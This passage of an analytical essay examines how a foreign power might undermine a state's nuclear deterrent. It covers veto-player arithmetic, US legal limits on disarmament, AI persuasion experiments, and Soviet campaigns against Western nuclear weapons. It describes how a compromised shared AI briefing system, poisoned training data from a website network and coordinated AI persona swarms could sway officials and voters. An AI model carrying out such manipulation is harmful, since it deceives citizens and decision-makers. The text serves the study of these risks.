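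Russia's Perimeter system is the closest real equivalent to the "dead hand" that Goldstein and Salib imagined. Soviet engineers built it in the 1980s so that a surprise attack on Moscow could not prevent retaliation. As historians usually describe it, the leadership switches the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detect nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership fails, a small crew in a deep bunker can launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Russian officers have said it still works, though its current setup is secret.

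Perimeter, the North Korean plan and the British letters all provide for a leader who has been killed or cut off, but not for one who has changed his mind. A compliant Russian president could leave Perimeter switched off, and a compliant prime minister could write four letters forbidding retaliation. Delegation would survive a leader's capture only if that leader could not easily revoke it. Few rulers would want to give their officers that much freedom, least of all a dictator who fears a coup.

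### Who has to agree to dismantle

In the United States, scrapping the force involves many more people than declining to use it. For years Congress put a clause in each annual defence act forbidding the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the act that became law in December 2025 made this minimum permanent unless Congress votes to change it. The act also protects all 450 launch sites, 50 more than 400 missiles require. The missiles must be "operationally available" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*), so a president could not comply by leaving broken ones in the silos. Congress also authorised $1.2 billion more for the next land-based missile than the president requested.

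This minimum covers only land-based missiles, which carry about 400 of roughly 1,700 deployed strategic warheads on PolicyRisk's figures. For submarines and bombers, the law mainly requires explanations and delays:

- Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a president who recommends more than a trivial cut to the stockpile must certify whether it would leave the United States with fewer warheads than Russia. If it would, the head of Strategic Command reports on whether the cut would weaken deterrence, and Congress must receive that report unaltered at least 60 days before the cut.
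- The president must also send Congress certifications 60 days before reducing the number of missiles, submarines or bombers, under another section of the U.S. Code.
- Changes to the structure of the strategic forces require 180 days' notice, according to PolicyRisk's *Reports to Congress on the Modification of the Force Structure*.
- A unilateral change of more than 20 per cent requires a full review of nuclear policy first, according to PolicyRisk's *Unilateral Change in Nuclear Weapons Stockpile of the United States*. Cuts under a treaty that the Senate has approved are exempt.

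None of these four rules lets Congress or the general refuse a cut, but they give its opponents several months and an official document to use against it. A determined president could in principle comply with all four and end up with 400 missiles in silos whose locations are public, which an enemy could target far more easily than submarines at sea. Congress could pass a new law in the meantime, but it would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. It could also refuse to fund the work, which doesn't require the president's signature. All this assumes that a president who wants to disarm obeys the law and that Congress makes him, and by V-Dem's measure Congress's ability to constrain the president weakened considerably in 2025.

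Other democracies have fewer legal obstacles to giving up weapons. A British government with a reliable majority could cancel its submarines, and France scrapped its land-based missiles after President Jacques Chirac announced the decision in 1996. South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, did so with the agreement of very few people. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of its six bombs in 1990 and told parliament in 1993, when the work was over. Israel's secrecy might allow something similar, though a rival that had brought about the decision would need a way to confirm that it had been carried out.

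North Korea's law describes the country's nuclear status as irreversible, but Kim could still reverse it because no court or parliament can hold him to it. In autocracies, the armed forces are likely to be a greater obstacle than the law. Missile force officers' careers and budgets depend on the missiles. Even if they have no formal say in a decision to disarm, they can resist it by working slowly, hiding equipment or looking for allies against the ruler.

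### Counting veto players

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.3 chance of capturing any given veto player. If one compliant president is enough to prevent use, the attacker's chance of success is 0.3. If dismantling needs the president, both houses of the legislature and the head of the armed forces, and capturing one doesn't affect the chance of capturing another, the chance of getting all four is

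0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

That is less than 1 per cent, so on these numbers the attacker is about 37 times as likely to prevent use as to cause disarmament.

But extra veto players make a deterrent safer only when the attacker needs a decision to be approved. If four people had to agree before a launch, an attacker who wanted to prevent it would need to capture only one of them, and its chance of success would rise to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. If any one of four commanders could launch alone, the attacker would have to capture all four, and its chance would again be 0.0081.

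This matters for proposals to limit the American president's launch authority. Requiring other people's consent for every launch would restrain a reckless president, but it would also give a foreign power more ways to prevent retaliation. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, one of several bills listed by the Congressional Research Service, addresses first use. People on both sides of the debate accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress.

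The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose all four veto players rely on the same thing, such as an AI system that prepares their briefings, and the attacker has a 25 per cent chance of compromising it. If it succeeds, it captures each player with probability 0.9, and if it fails, with probability 0.1. Any one player, considered alone, is no easier to capture than before:

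0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

But the chance of capturing all four is now

0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.164

That is about twenty times the earlier figure. If winning over one of the four veto players always meant winning over the rest, the chance would be 0.3, and the other three would add no protection.

A ruling party can sway several bodies at once. China's military commission, top party leadership and legislature are separate, but a change in the party line would probably bring all of them along. A disciplined party in a democracy can have a similar effect when it controls both the executive and the legislature. Appointments can also make one decision-maker less independent of another. In Pakistan, the army chief recommends the nuclear commander, so an estimate that treats the two men as independent obstacles overstates how hard it would be to win both over.

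A common AI supplier might matter even more, because it could reach people who otherwise disagree. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) discusses how an error or deliberate manipulation in one AI model could spread through connected military and intelligence systems. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries mainly about a mistaken launch, but the same mechanism could weaken a deterrent. For example, a president, an opposition senator's staff and an analyst at Strategic Command could all ask the same model whether nuclear-armed submarines are worth the money. Shanahan also warns that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive.

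In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems, though he thought indirect use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. The variety of older equipment may offer some protection, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications. But it helps less if officials use one model to summarise the output of all these systems.

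Competition between parties gives a democracy some protection against a single party line, but much less against reliance on a single AI supplier, unless the parties and government agencies deliberately use different suppliers.

### Restoring a deterrent

A rival that ends a state's nuclear deterrent also has to stop it from being restored. A leader's unwillingness to use nuclear weapons is the easiest outcome to reverse, because a successor may be willing. A new British prime minister writes new letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's missile submarines on taking office, and a new American president has full authority to order a launch from the moment of inauguration.

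An attacker that had captured the president might still face retaliation for a nuclear strike. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can immediately transfer the president's powers to the vice president, although they need the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress if the president objects. They could hardly do this in the ten minutes or so available to launch before the attacker's missiles land. But surviving submarines could retaliate even if the vice president gave the order the next day.

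The attacker's estimate of the chance that the victim's leaders would fire, w, has to include everyone who might gain the power to order a strike while the weapons still work. Even a very small w can deter, so a 1 per cent chance that the cabinet would replace a passive president and retaliate might be enough. To end the deterrent by winning over the leader, a rival would also have to be nearly sure that his successors would not fire, or keep its demands small enough that nobody thought of replacing him.

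In Pakistan, the officer corps has historically provided this kind of continuity. According to an account published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, nuclear management stayed steady through repeated changes of government because the army chief had become the arbiter of security policy. That would help if a foreign power won over a prime minister. If it won over the army chief, he could retire the officers who objected. Parliament could remove him only by a two-thirds vote, and he has lifelong immunity from prosecution, so the officers' remaining option might be a coup.

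Courts are unlikely to restore a deterrent anywhere, partly because judges cannot make a leader willing to retaliate. An American judge could in principle order a president to keep 400 missiles deployed, but courts there have often avoided ruling on defence disputes between Congress and the president. In Russia, China and North Korea, no court could overrule the leader on this.

Dismantling is easy to reverse at first and much harder later. Missiles can return to empty silos, which the American rule protecting 50 spare launch sites helps make possible, and warheads waiting to be taken apart can go back into service. Once the warheads are gone, a country needs factories and skilled people to build new ones. The United States never closed its weapons laboratories, yet the Federation of American Scientists reports that developing new or modified weapons there usually takes 10 to 15 years, which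 a new programme aims to cut to five.

Under subordination, the arsenal stays intact, so a successor who broke with the foreign patron would immediately have a working deterrent. The patron would therefore want to choose the successor too, or persuade the captured leader to start dismantling the arsenal while still in office. Dismantling it would require the cooperation of the officers, legislators and technicians whom the patron had avoided by capturing only the leader.

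## Persuading voters and parties in nuclear-armed democracies

Voters are the obvious target for political warfare in a democracy. Winning over enough American officials to dismantle the nuclear arsenal would be difficult, but voters can replace the president, the whole House of Representatives and a third of the Senate on a single day.

A campaign aimed at voters has to change their opinions, turn those opinions into votes, elect a government willing to disarm, and keep it in office until disarmament is complete. Researchers have tested the first step in large experiments, and AI does well at it. There is much less evidence about the later steps, which look harder.

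### Conversations with a persuasive chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their minds. The researchers compared 76,977 responses with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

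Conversation with a model was between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than one point. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of producing so many claims.

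People are harder to persuade about a presidential candidate they already know. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature* study, and *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the main results. In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, tested before their 2025 elections, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

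According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, because someone can move a point towards the other candidate on such a scale and still prefer their own. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the same team found double-digit effects in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions about nuclear submarines are probably closer to opinions about psychedelics than to opinions about Donald Trump, since most people rarely think about submarines or psychedelics.

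Newer chatbots are more persuasive than older ones. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested later models and found them clearly more persuasive than the advertisements. A chatbot conversation raised support for charging illegal immigrants the lower in-state rate of college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5.

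AI was also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against opponents including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

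Today's models seem to out-persuade debaters by supplying many more claims. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared. People can read only so fast, so supplying still more claims may add little. Hackenburg's 2025 experiments also imply that ten times the computing power would add only about 1.6 points. A superintelligent persuader several steps beyond Bill Clinton, as Scott Alexander imagines, would presumably need a better understanding of people. These experiments can't show whether such a persuader is possible, but they provide little sign of one yet.

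*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with eight real British petitions, including the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's "Stop the risk of nuclear war". Across the eight, a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign with their own name and email address, and the results were fairly consistent between petitions. In a second experiment, which didn't include the nuclear petition, the effect was 19.7 points.

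Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, while the changes of opinion came mostly from people who didn't. A foreign power could therefore use AI to make a disarmament movement larger and more active without converting many opponents. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, whereas voting for a different party usually means giving up something else the voter wants.

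### When voters can ignore the message

The researchers in all these experiments paid people to take part. Voters at home can close the chat, and most would never open it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and note that earlier AI research mostly measured acceptance. After including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning. But they thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more television advertisements but can't easily find more people who want to argue with a chatbot.

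Older evidence from real campaigns suggests that it is hard to sway a whole electorate. Vargiu and Nai, citing the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a similar point in its title.

Effects also fade, and estimates of how quickly vary a good deal:

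| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, British issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American candidates, reported by Vargiu and Nai | 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, British issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The last row is the most useful for nuclear policy, because that policy changes over years. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But these people had usually had only one conversation on the issue, and nobody knows whether talking to the same AI every week would sustain the effect or make them lose interest.

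A campaign might not have to attract an audience if it joins conversations people are already having. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these personas. In a local Facebook group near a submarine base, for example, some might post for months about schools and parking before several began, apparently independently, to express worry about the cost of the submarines. The aim would be to make residents think their neighbours had changed their minds, since people often take their opinions from those around them.

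Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They also report that in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, which is a discouraging precedent for an attacker. They argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the extra posts would reach or interest the other 99 per cent of users.

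Current models will often help with this work. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. The share of responses that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor exaggerated it ranged from 9.3 per cent for a model from the French company Mistral to 91 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 44.5 per cent of requests but never exaggerated a claim, whereas Mistral's Ministral models exaggerated claims in more than 60 per cent of responses.

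Some of the safer models scored well by avoiding political posts in general. Refusals would do little to stop a state that leads the world in AI, because it could train a model that doesn't refuse. They protect better against poorer attackers, but still imperfectly. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by training a second model to choose its most convincing replies.

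A more promising approach for an attacker would be to influence the assistants that voters already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so an attacker would not have to lure them into a conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone who gained control of these systems could run a persuasion campaign quickly and on a large scale. An outsider might also try to change what the models learn. Quelle and colleagues describe a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some analysts think the network was meant to influence AI training data.

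Results from the same benchmark suggest how an assistant could favour one country. For all but one of the Chinese models, compliance with requests to write posts was 55 to 78 percentage points lower when the claim was factually grounded but critical of China than when it was similar but harmless. A voter who asked such a model about China's nuclear build-up might get a reassuring but incomplete answer without knowing that anyone was trying to persuade them.

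### How many votes this could move

Suppose that a conversation with AI makes an extra 4 people in every 100 vote for a particular party. This is generous, because the 4-point effect in the American experiment was on a scale of support for a candidate, not on votes. Suppose too that the campaign reaches 20 per cent of voters and that 40 per cent of the effect lasts until election day. The party's share of the vote then rises by

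4 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.32 percentage points

If a party takes 0.32 points of the vote from its main opponent, the gap between them changes by 0.64 points, which can be enough to change the result of a close election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.2 points, Arizona by 0.3 and Wisconsin by just under 0.64. A uniform shift of 0.32 points from Biden to Trump would barely have reversed all three and left the electoral college tied. But reaching 20 per cent of the voters in that election would have required conversations with more than 30 million people.

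The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 14 per cent of the effect remains, as in the longest follow-up, the gain falls to 0.11 points. If the conversations take place in the last few days and the effect doesn't fade, the gain rises to 0.8 points. With a 10-point effect like the ones in Canada and Poland, and an assistant that reaches 80 per cent of voters, the gain is 3.2 points even if 60 per cent of the effect fades. Future AI could probably increase reach more than the other two numbers in the calculation, because people can choose to use an assistant every day for reasons unrelated to politics.

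A gain of about 3 points would match what foreign powers achieved by older methods. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened to help one side, about one in nine of the competitive national elections for executive office in that period. He estimated that the help raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average, and that open interventions worked better than secret ones.

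But the two powers did not choose elections at random. They usually needed a local party that would accept their help and had little reason to spend money on a race already decided. The estimate is too high if they tended to back parties that were gaining anyway, and too low if they tended to rescue parties in trouble. Statistical controls help only with differences researchers can measure. The interventions also included threats to cut off aid and promises of new money, which a superpower could make to a small country much more credibly than anyone could to Britain or the United States today.

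Still, Levin's figures are a reason not to dismiss foreign interference, even though each message has a small effect. A 3-point swing decides many elections, but it would not necessarily decide what happens to a country's nuclear weapons.

### Winning an election without changing nuclear policy

Voters choose between parties that have positions on many issues, including taxes, hospitals and immigration. If every party likely to govern wants to keep nuclear weapons, an attacker cannot bring about disarmament by changing which of them wins. The attacker would have to make disarmament popular enough for a large party to adopt it, or help a small party that already supports it become many times larger.

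Britain is the most promising of the three Western nuclear powers for an attacker trying to persuade a country to disarm, because its disarmament movement is well established and a majority in the House of Commons can cancel the nuclear programme. But support for the deterrent crosses party lines. In 2016 the Commons voted by 472 to 117 to replace the submarines that carry the Trident missiles. At the 2024 general election, Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats all promised to keep nuclear weapons. The Greens promised to dismantle them and won four of the 650 seats with less than 7 per cent of the vote.

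The Greens' poll ratings rose well above that after Zack Polanski became leader in September 2025, and a governing party without a majority might need their votes. Disarmament would be one of many things they could ask for in return. The closest precedent is the coalition of 2010 to 2015, when the Liberal Democrats were sceptical about replacing the submarines with a similar fleet. They got an official review of the alternatives, and the government put off the main decision until after the next election, but the Commons then voted for the replacement.

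British polls usually find more people in favour of keeping nuclear weapons than of giving them up, although the results depend on the wording and on whether the question mentions the cost. An attacker might find it easier to influence opinion on Scottish independence. All of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines operate from Faslane, on the west coast of Scotland, and their warheads are stored nearby at Coulport. The Scottish National Party wants both sites free of nuclear weapons, and before the 2014 independence referendum the Scottish government said it aimed to remove the weapons within the first term of an independent parliament.

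A foreign power trying to help Scotland leave the United Kingdom could talk about oil revenue or pensions, without having to persuade anyone about deterrence. Scotland voted against independence by about 55 per cent to 45, so around 5.3 per cent of voters would have had to switch to change the result. That is about seventeen times the shift in the calculation above, but recent polls have been much closer to even.

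Scottish independence would not disarm the rest of the United Kingdom. Its government could negotiate to keep using the Faslane submarine base for some years or build new facilities in England or Wales. Either would be expensive and politically difficult, and finding a site for the warheads might be the hardest part. An attacker could reasonably hope for a period in which London considered giving up its nuclear weapons, but that would fall far short of disarmament. The Scottish government also cannot hold another referendum whenever polls are favorable, because the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it needs Westminster's consent.

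France offers fewer openings. Presidents of the left and the right have kept the nuclear force, and national independence is a large part of its appeal, so even parties that distrust NATO can support it. The Greens and the Communists have been more critical, but their candidates together won only about 7 per cent of the vote in the 2022 presidential election. A French president also needs a majority of the vote, in a run-off if no candidate wins one in the first round, so a small party can't easily use the balance of power to put a supporter of disarmament into the office that controls the weapons. The next presidential election is due in April 2027.

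In the United States, neither major party proposes to give up nuclear weapons. They argue about how many weapons to keep, what they cost, and whether the country still needs missiles in silos. A foreign campaign might sway that argument, perhaps by helping opponents of the land-based missiles in a few close congressional races. The arsenal would then be smaller, but the submarines still at sea would preserve the deterrent.

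### The smaller electorates inside parties

It takes far fewer people to change a party's leader or position than to win a general election. About 420,000 people voted in the British Labour Party's 2015 leadership contest, and many of them had joined or registered only that year. About 32 million voted in the 2017 general election. Jeremy Corbyn, a longtime member of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, won the leadership with almost 60 per cent of the vote. Within a month, he told the BBC that he would never use nuclear weapons as prime minister.

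Labour members had plenty of domestic reasons to choose Corbyn, and there is no good evidence that a foreign power arranged his election as leader. The case shows that an opponent of nuclear weapons can come close to power without changing his party's policy. Corbyn could not get Labour to promise disarmament. Trade unions with members in the shipyards wanted the new submarines, which the party's 2017 manifesto supported. Yet Labour finished less than three points behind the Conservatives that year, and as prime minister Corbyn would have written the submarines' letters of last resort.

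Britain would then have had a working arsenal and a leader who had publicly promised not to use it. This unwillingness to use the arsenal would not have needed Parliament's approval. A rival could not have been certain that he meant the promise or would keep it after an attack on London, and even a small chance of retaliation can deter. But a government that doubts its own deterrent may give way in a crisis long before anyone tests it, and allies who doubt it may start looking for other ways to protect themselves.

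AI might be more useful in a party leadership contest than in a general election. Party members are easier to identify, already talk about politics, and are more likely to sit through a long conversation about it. The petition experiments suggest that AI is good at getting sympathisers to act, so it might also persuade them to pay a small fee to vote for a leader, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this. American primaries have a similar weakness, since a determined minority can choose a candidate whom most of the country wouldn't have picked.

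An attacker could also mislead politicians about what voters want. In Senate testimony published by Brookings (2023), a researcher warned that AI could fill elected officials' inboxes with many distinct messages and give them a false picture of public opinion. If an MP in a marginal seat received 3,000 different letters against Trident, some with accurate local details, she might soften her position although hardly any of her constituents had changed theirs. Opinion polls and door-to-door canvassing would each be a partial check.

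Harassment could have a similar effect. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that send large volumes of tailored abuse to politicians, academics and journalists until some of them withdraw from public life. A party that had lost its best-informed defenders of the deterrent would be easier to sway in its next internal debate. But politicians under attack also attract sympathy and protection, especially if they can show the abuse comes from abroad.

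### Rival parties, the press and the next election

In almost all of these experiments, only one side made an argument. A real disarmament campaign would face electoral opponents who could also use AI. If the Conservatives and Labour both have good chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out. This protection depends on the parties having systems of similar quality, so it would be weakest if a foreign state had much better AI than anyone in the target country, as writers about superintelligence fear.

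Domestic politicians still have the advantage that some voters already know and trust them. The human persuaders who lost to AI were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not outperform people whom the audience already knows and trusts. A retired submariner explaining to his neighbours why he believes in the deterrent might persuade them better than a champion debater would.

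However, a party that gains from foreign help may prefer not to investigate or expose it. Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic political elites are among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict tools they expect to use. Most of the arguments in a disarmament campaign would also be legitimate. Nuclear weapons are expensive and dangerous, and many citizens opposed them long before AI, including during the Soviet campaigns against the neutron bomb and the Euromissiles. A government that treated every opponent of Trident as a foreign agent would damage its own democracy and probably lose the argument.

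A free press can help by checking claims and tracing who pays for them. People seem to need this help, since in the 2026 contest with human experts, whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Journalists and researchers have exposed many influence operations, and the Brookings testimony relies on them to continue. A dictator who had banned independent newspapers would have to rely on security services that might hesitate to bring him bad news.

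But exposure takes time, and it doesn't always restore confidence. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers might welcome discovery, because people who know that many online voices are fake come to distrust the real ones. The response to suspected interference can also be disruptive, as when Romania annulled a presidential vote in 2024. The quality of this defence also varies between democracies and over time, as the recent decline in American media freedom shows.

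Regular changes of government probably help protect the arsenal, because they limit how long the effects of one successful foreign influence campaign can last. A British government that chose to disarm would face another general election within five years. If the campaign's effect on voters had mostly faded by then, opponents of disarmament could win and return the submarines to patrol, provided that the submarines, warheads and trained crews still existed. To prevent this, the foreign power would have to keep campaigning for years, during which cost estimates, by-elections and arguments with allies could each bring the subject back to voters' attention.

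Regular elections also give the attacker more chances. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a campaign has a 5 per cent chance of producing a disarming government at each election. If the chances are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in five elections is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A government that then stopped the patrols and dismantled the warheads within one term could leave its successor with no warheads to send back to sea. Spreading the irreversible steps over two parliaments would be a sensible safeguard, because voters could reject the policy before the last warhead was dismantled. British law does not require this, and a government with a safe majority could repeal such a requirement.

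## Soviet campaigns against Western nuclear weapons as a test case

In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union worked hard to turn Western publics against Western nuclear weapons. This is the closest case to an autocracy using democracies' politics to attack their nuclear forces, and historians can now read some of the files on it.

The Soviet campaigns are an imperfect test case because the two biggest, against the neutron bomb in 1977 and 1978 and against medium-range missiles from 1979 to 1983, concerned American weapons meant for Western Europe. The United States would have kept its submarines, bombers and long-range missiles even if both campaigns had succeeded. Only Britain risked losing its whole deterrent, because the Labour Party promised in 1983 to give up the country's nuclear weapons, but the evidence of a Soviet role is weakest there.

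Soviet officials called this kind of work "active measures". The Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" in the West and the Developing World* (2021), a paper from the Reagan administration's files, gives examples such as a forged American government document in Western Europe and false rumours of American involvement in a coup attempt. In West Germany the KGB worked with the HVA, the foreign branch of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Maddrell writes in *Cooperation between the HVA and the KGB, 1951-89* that the two services agreed annual plans. One of their operations, code-named Mars, encouraged disarmament, and another, Flank, aimed to weaken NATO.

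### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small thermonuclear weapon that produces less blast and more radiation than an ordinary one. The US Army wanted it for the Lance, a short-range missile stationed in Europe, to stop Soviet tanks with less damage to the surrounding area. On 6 June 1977 the *Washington Post* reported that the federal budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". President Jimmy Carter learned about the programme from the article, according to *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015).

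An American newspaper started the controversy. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, then attacked the weapon in his party's newspaper, arguing that morality mattered more than solidarity within NATO. *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (Nehring and Ziemann, 2011) traces the first large West German peace movement of the period to this episode.

The Soviet campaign began about a month after the *Post* article. The CIA tracked more than 3,000 items of Soviet commentary a week, according to a September 1977 study that it later sent to Congress and released with *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978* (1978). Hardly any of the items concerned the neutron bomb in early July, but from 25 July to 14 August it received more attention than any other topic. The Moscow-controlled World Peace Council announced an international week of action in August. Its supporters demonstrated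 outside the American consulate in Istanbul, delivered protest notes in three West German cities and wrote to the United Nations from Peru.

The CIA thought these groups were meant to draw in non-communists so that a largely Soviet effort would look like a general public reaction. Criticism in the non-communist press was far more useful to Moscow than anything a communist party could publish. But the CIA also acknowledged that some of those newspapers had their own reasons, including "an honest dislike of the neutron bomb".

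De Graaf reports in *Stasi Operations in the Netherlands, 1979–89* that East Germany's ruling party and official peace council also gave about 120,000 guilders to the Dutch campaign "Stop the Neutron Bomb", which she describes as a communist front. According to the Wilson Center, the Dutch communist party organised the mass protests, though a church peace council was active separately. The campaign collected more than a million signatures, so the East German money came to roughly a tenth of a guilder per signature. The money may have been very effective, or most people who signed may have needed little persuading.

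On 7 April 1978, Carter deferred production of neutron weapons and said the final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint (*Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, 1978). The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* told American viewers that a right-wing Paris newspaper had run the headline "Carter gives in to Brezhnev".

The CIA finished its study seven months before the decision, so the study can't show whether the headline was right. When the agency called the campaign successful, it meant that the Soviets had stirred up critical comment. The CIA also had an interest in this finding. Congress was looking into the agency's own relations with the media, and an internal note recommended sending the study to a congressman because "it helps our cause to demonstrate the media capability of the Soviets".

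Viola concludes that Carter saw little military value in the weapon, feared that using it could lead to all-out nuclear war, and decided that it would do too much political damage. He rejects two older explanations, Carter's moral qualms and European reluctance to host the warheads. European reluctance may deserve more weight than he gives it. In August 1978 Carter wrote that he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed themselves to accepting it, which they had not done. Soviet propaganda presumably made that commitment harder and increased the political damage, so it probably contributed to the deferral, though nobody can say by how much, and Carter already doubted that the weapon was useful.

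Moscow also gained less than it seemed to. Carter quietly let component production go ahead. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered the warheads assembled and stored in the United States, and they never went to Europe.

### The Euromissiles

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, while offering to negotiate with Moscow over medium-range weapons. The Soviet Union was already deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach most of Europe. Opponents of the American missiles had about four years to stop them before deployment began.

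West German communists secretly organised one of the best-known protests. The Krefeld Appeal of November 1980 asked the government in Bonn to withdraw its consent to the American missiles and made no demand about the Soviet ones. Its organisers later claimed more than four million signatures. It appeared to come from concerned individuals, among them Petra Kelly of the Greens and Gert Bastian, a general who had just left the army. Udo Baron, writing in 2003 for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, used East German files to show that the German Peace Union, a communist front, was behind it. The Union had booked the largest hall in the Krefeld venue in the spring, months before its board officially decided to hold the meeting. One of its directors, Josef Weber, signed the final rental contract as a private citizen. The signature lists then went through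 his office and the donations through an account in his name.

Other operations ran alongside the appeal. De Graaf reports that the Stasi gave 100,000 Deutschmarks a year to Generals for Peace, a respected group of retired West European officers. In an almost ten-year operation code-named Tsunami, the KGB and the HVA released secret American documents, some of them forged, to suggest that the United States was planning a nuclear first strike.

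About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981. Two years later, more than a million joined protests across West Germany, including a human chain about 108 kilometres long, according to *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* by Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues. The Bundestag, the West German parliament, still approved the deployment of 108 Pershing II and 96 cruise missiles on 22 November 1983. Gassert counts 37 Bundestag discussions of the matter before that approval. The first missiles arrived within days of the vote.

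Voters had already made this outcome likely. In March 1983, with the movement near its peak, Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats, the firmest supporters of the missiles, won a solid victory, while the Greens entered parliament with only 27 seats. But Becker-Schaum and colleagues cite the journalist Josef Joffe, who thought economic and social issues had mattered more to voters than foreign policy.

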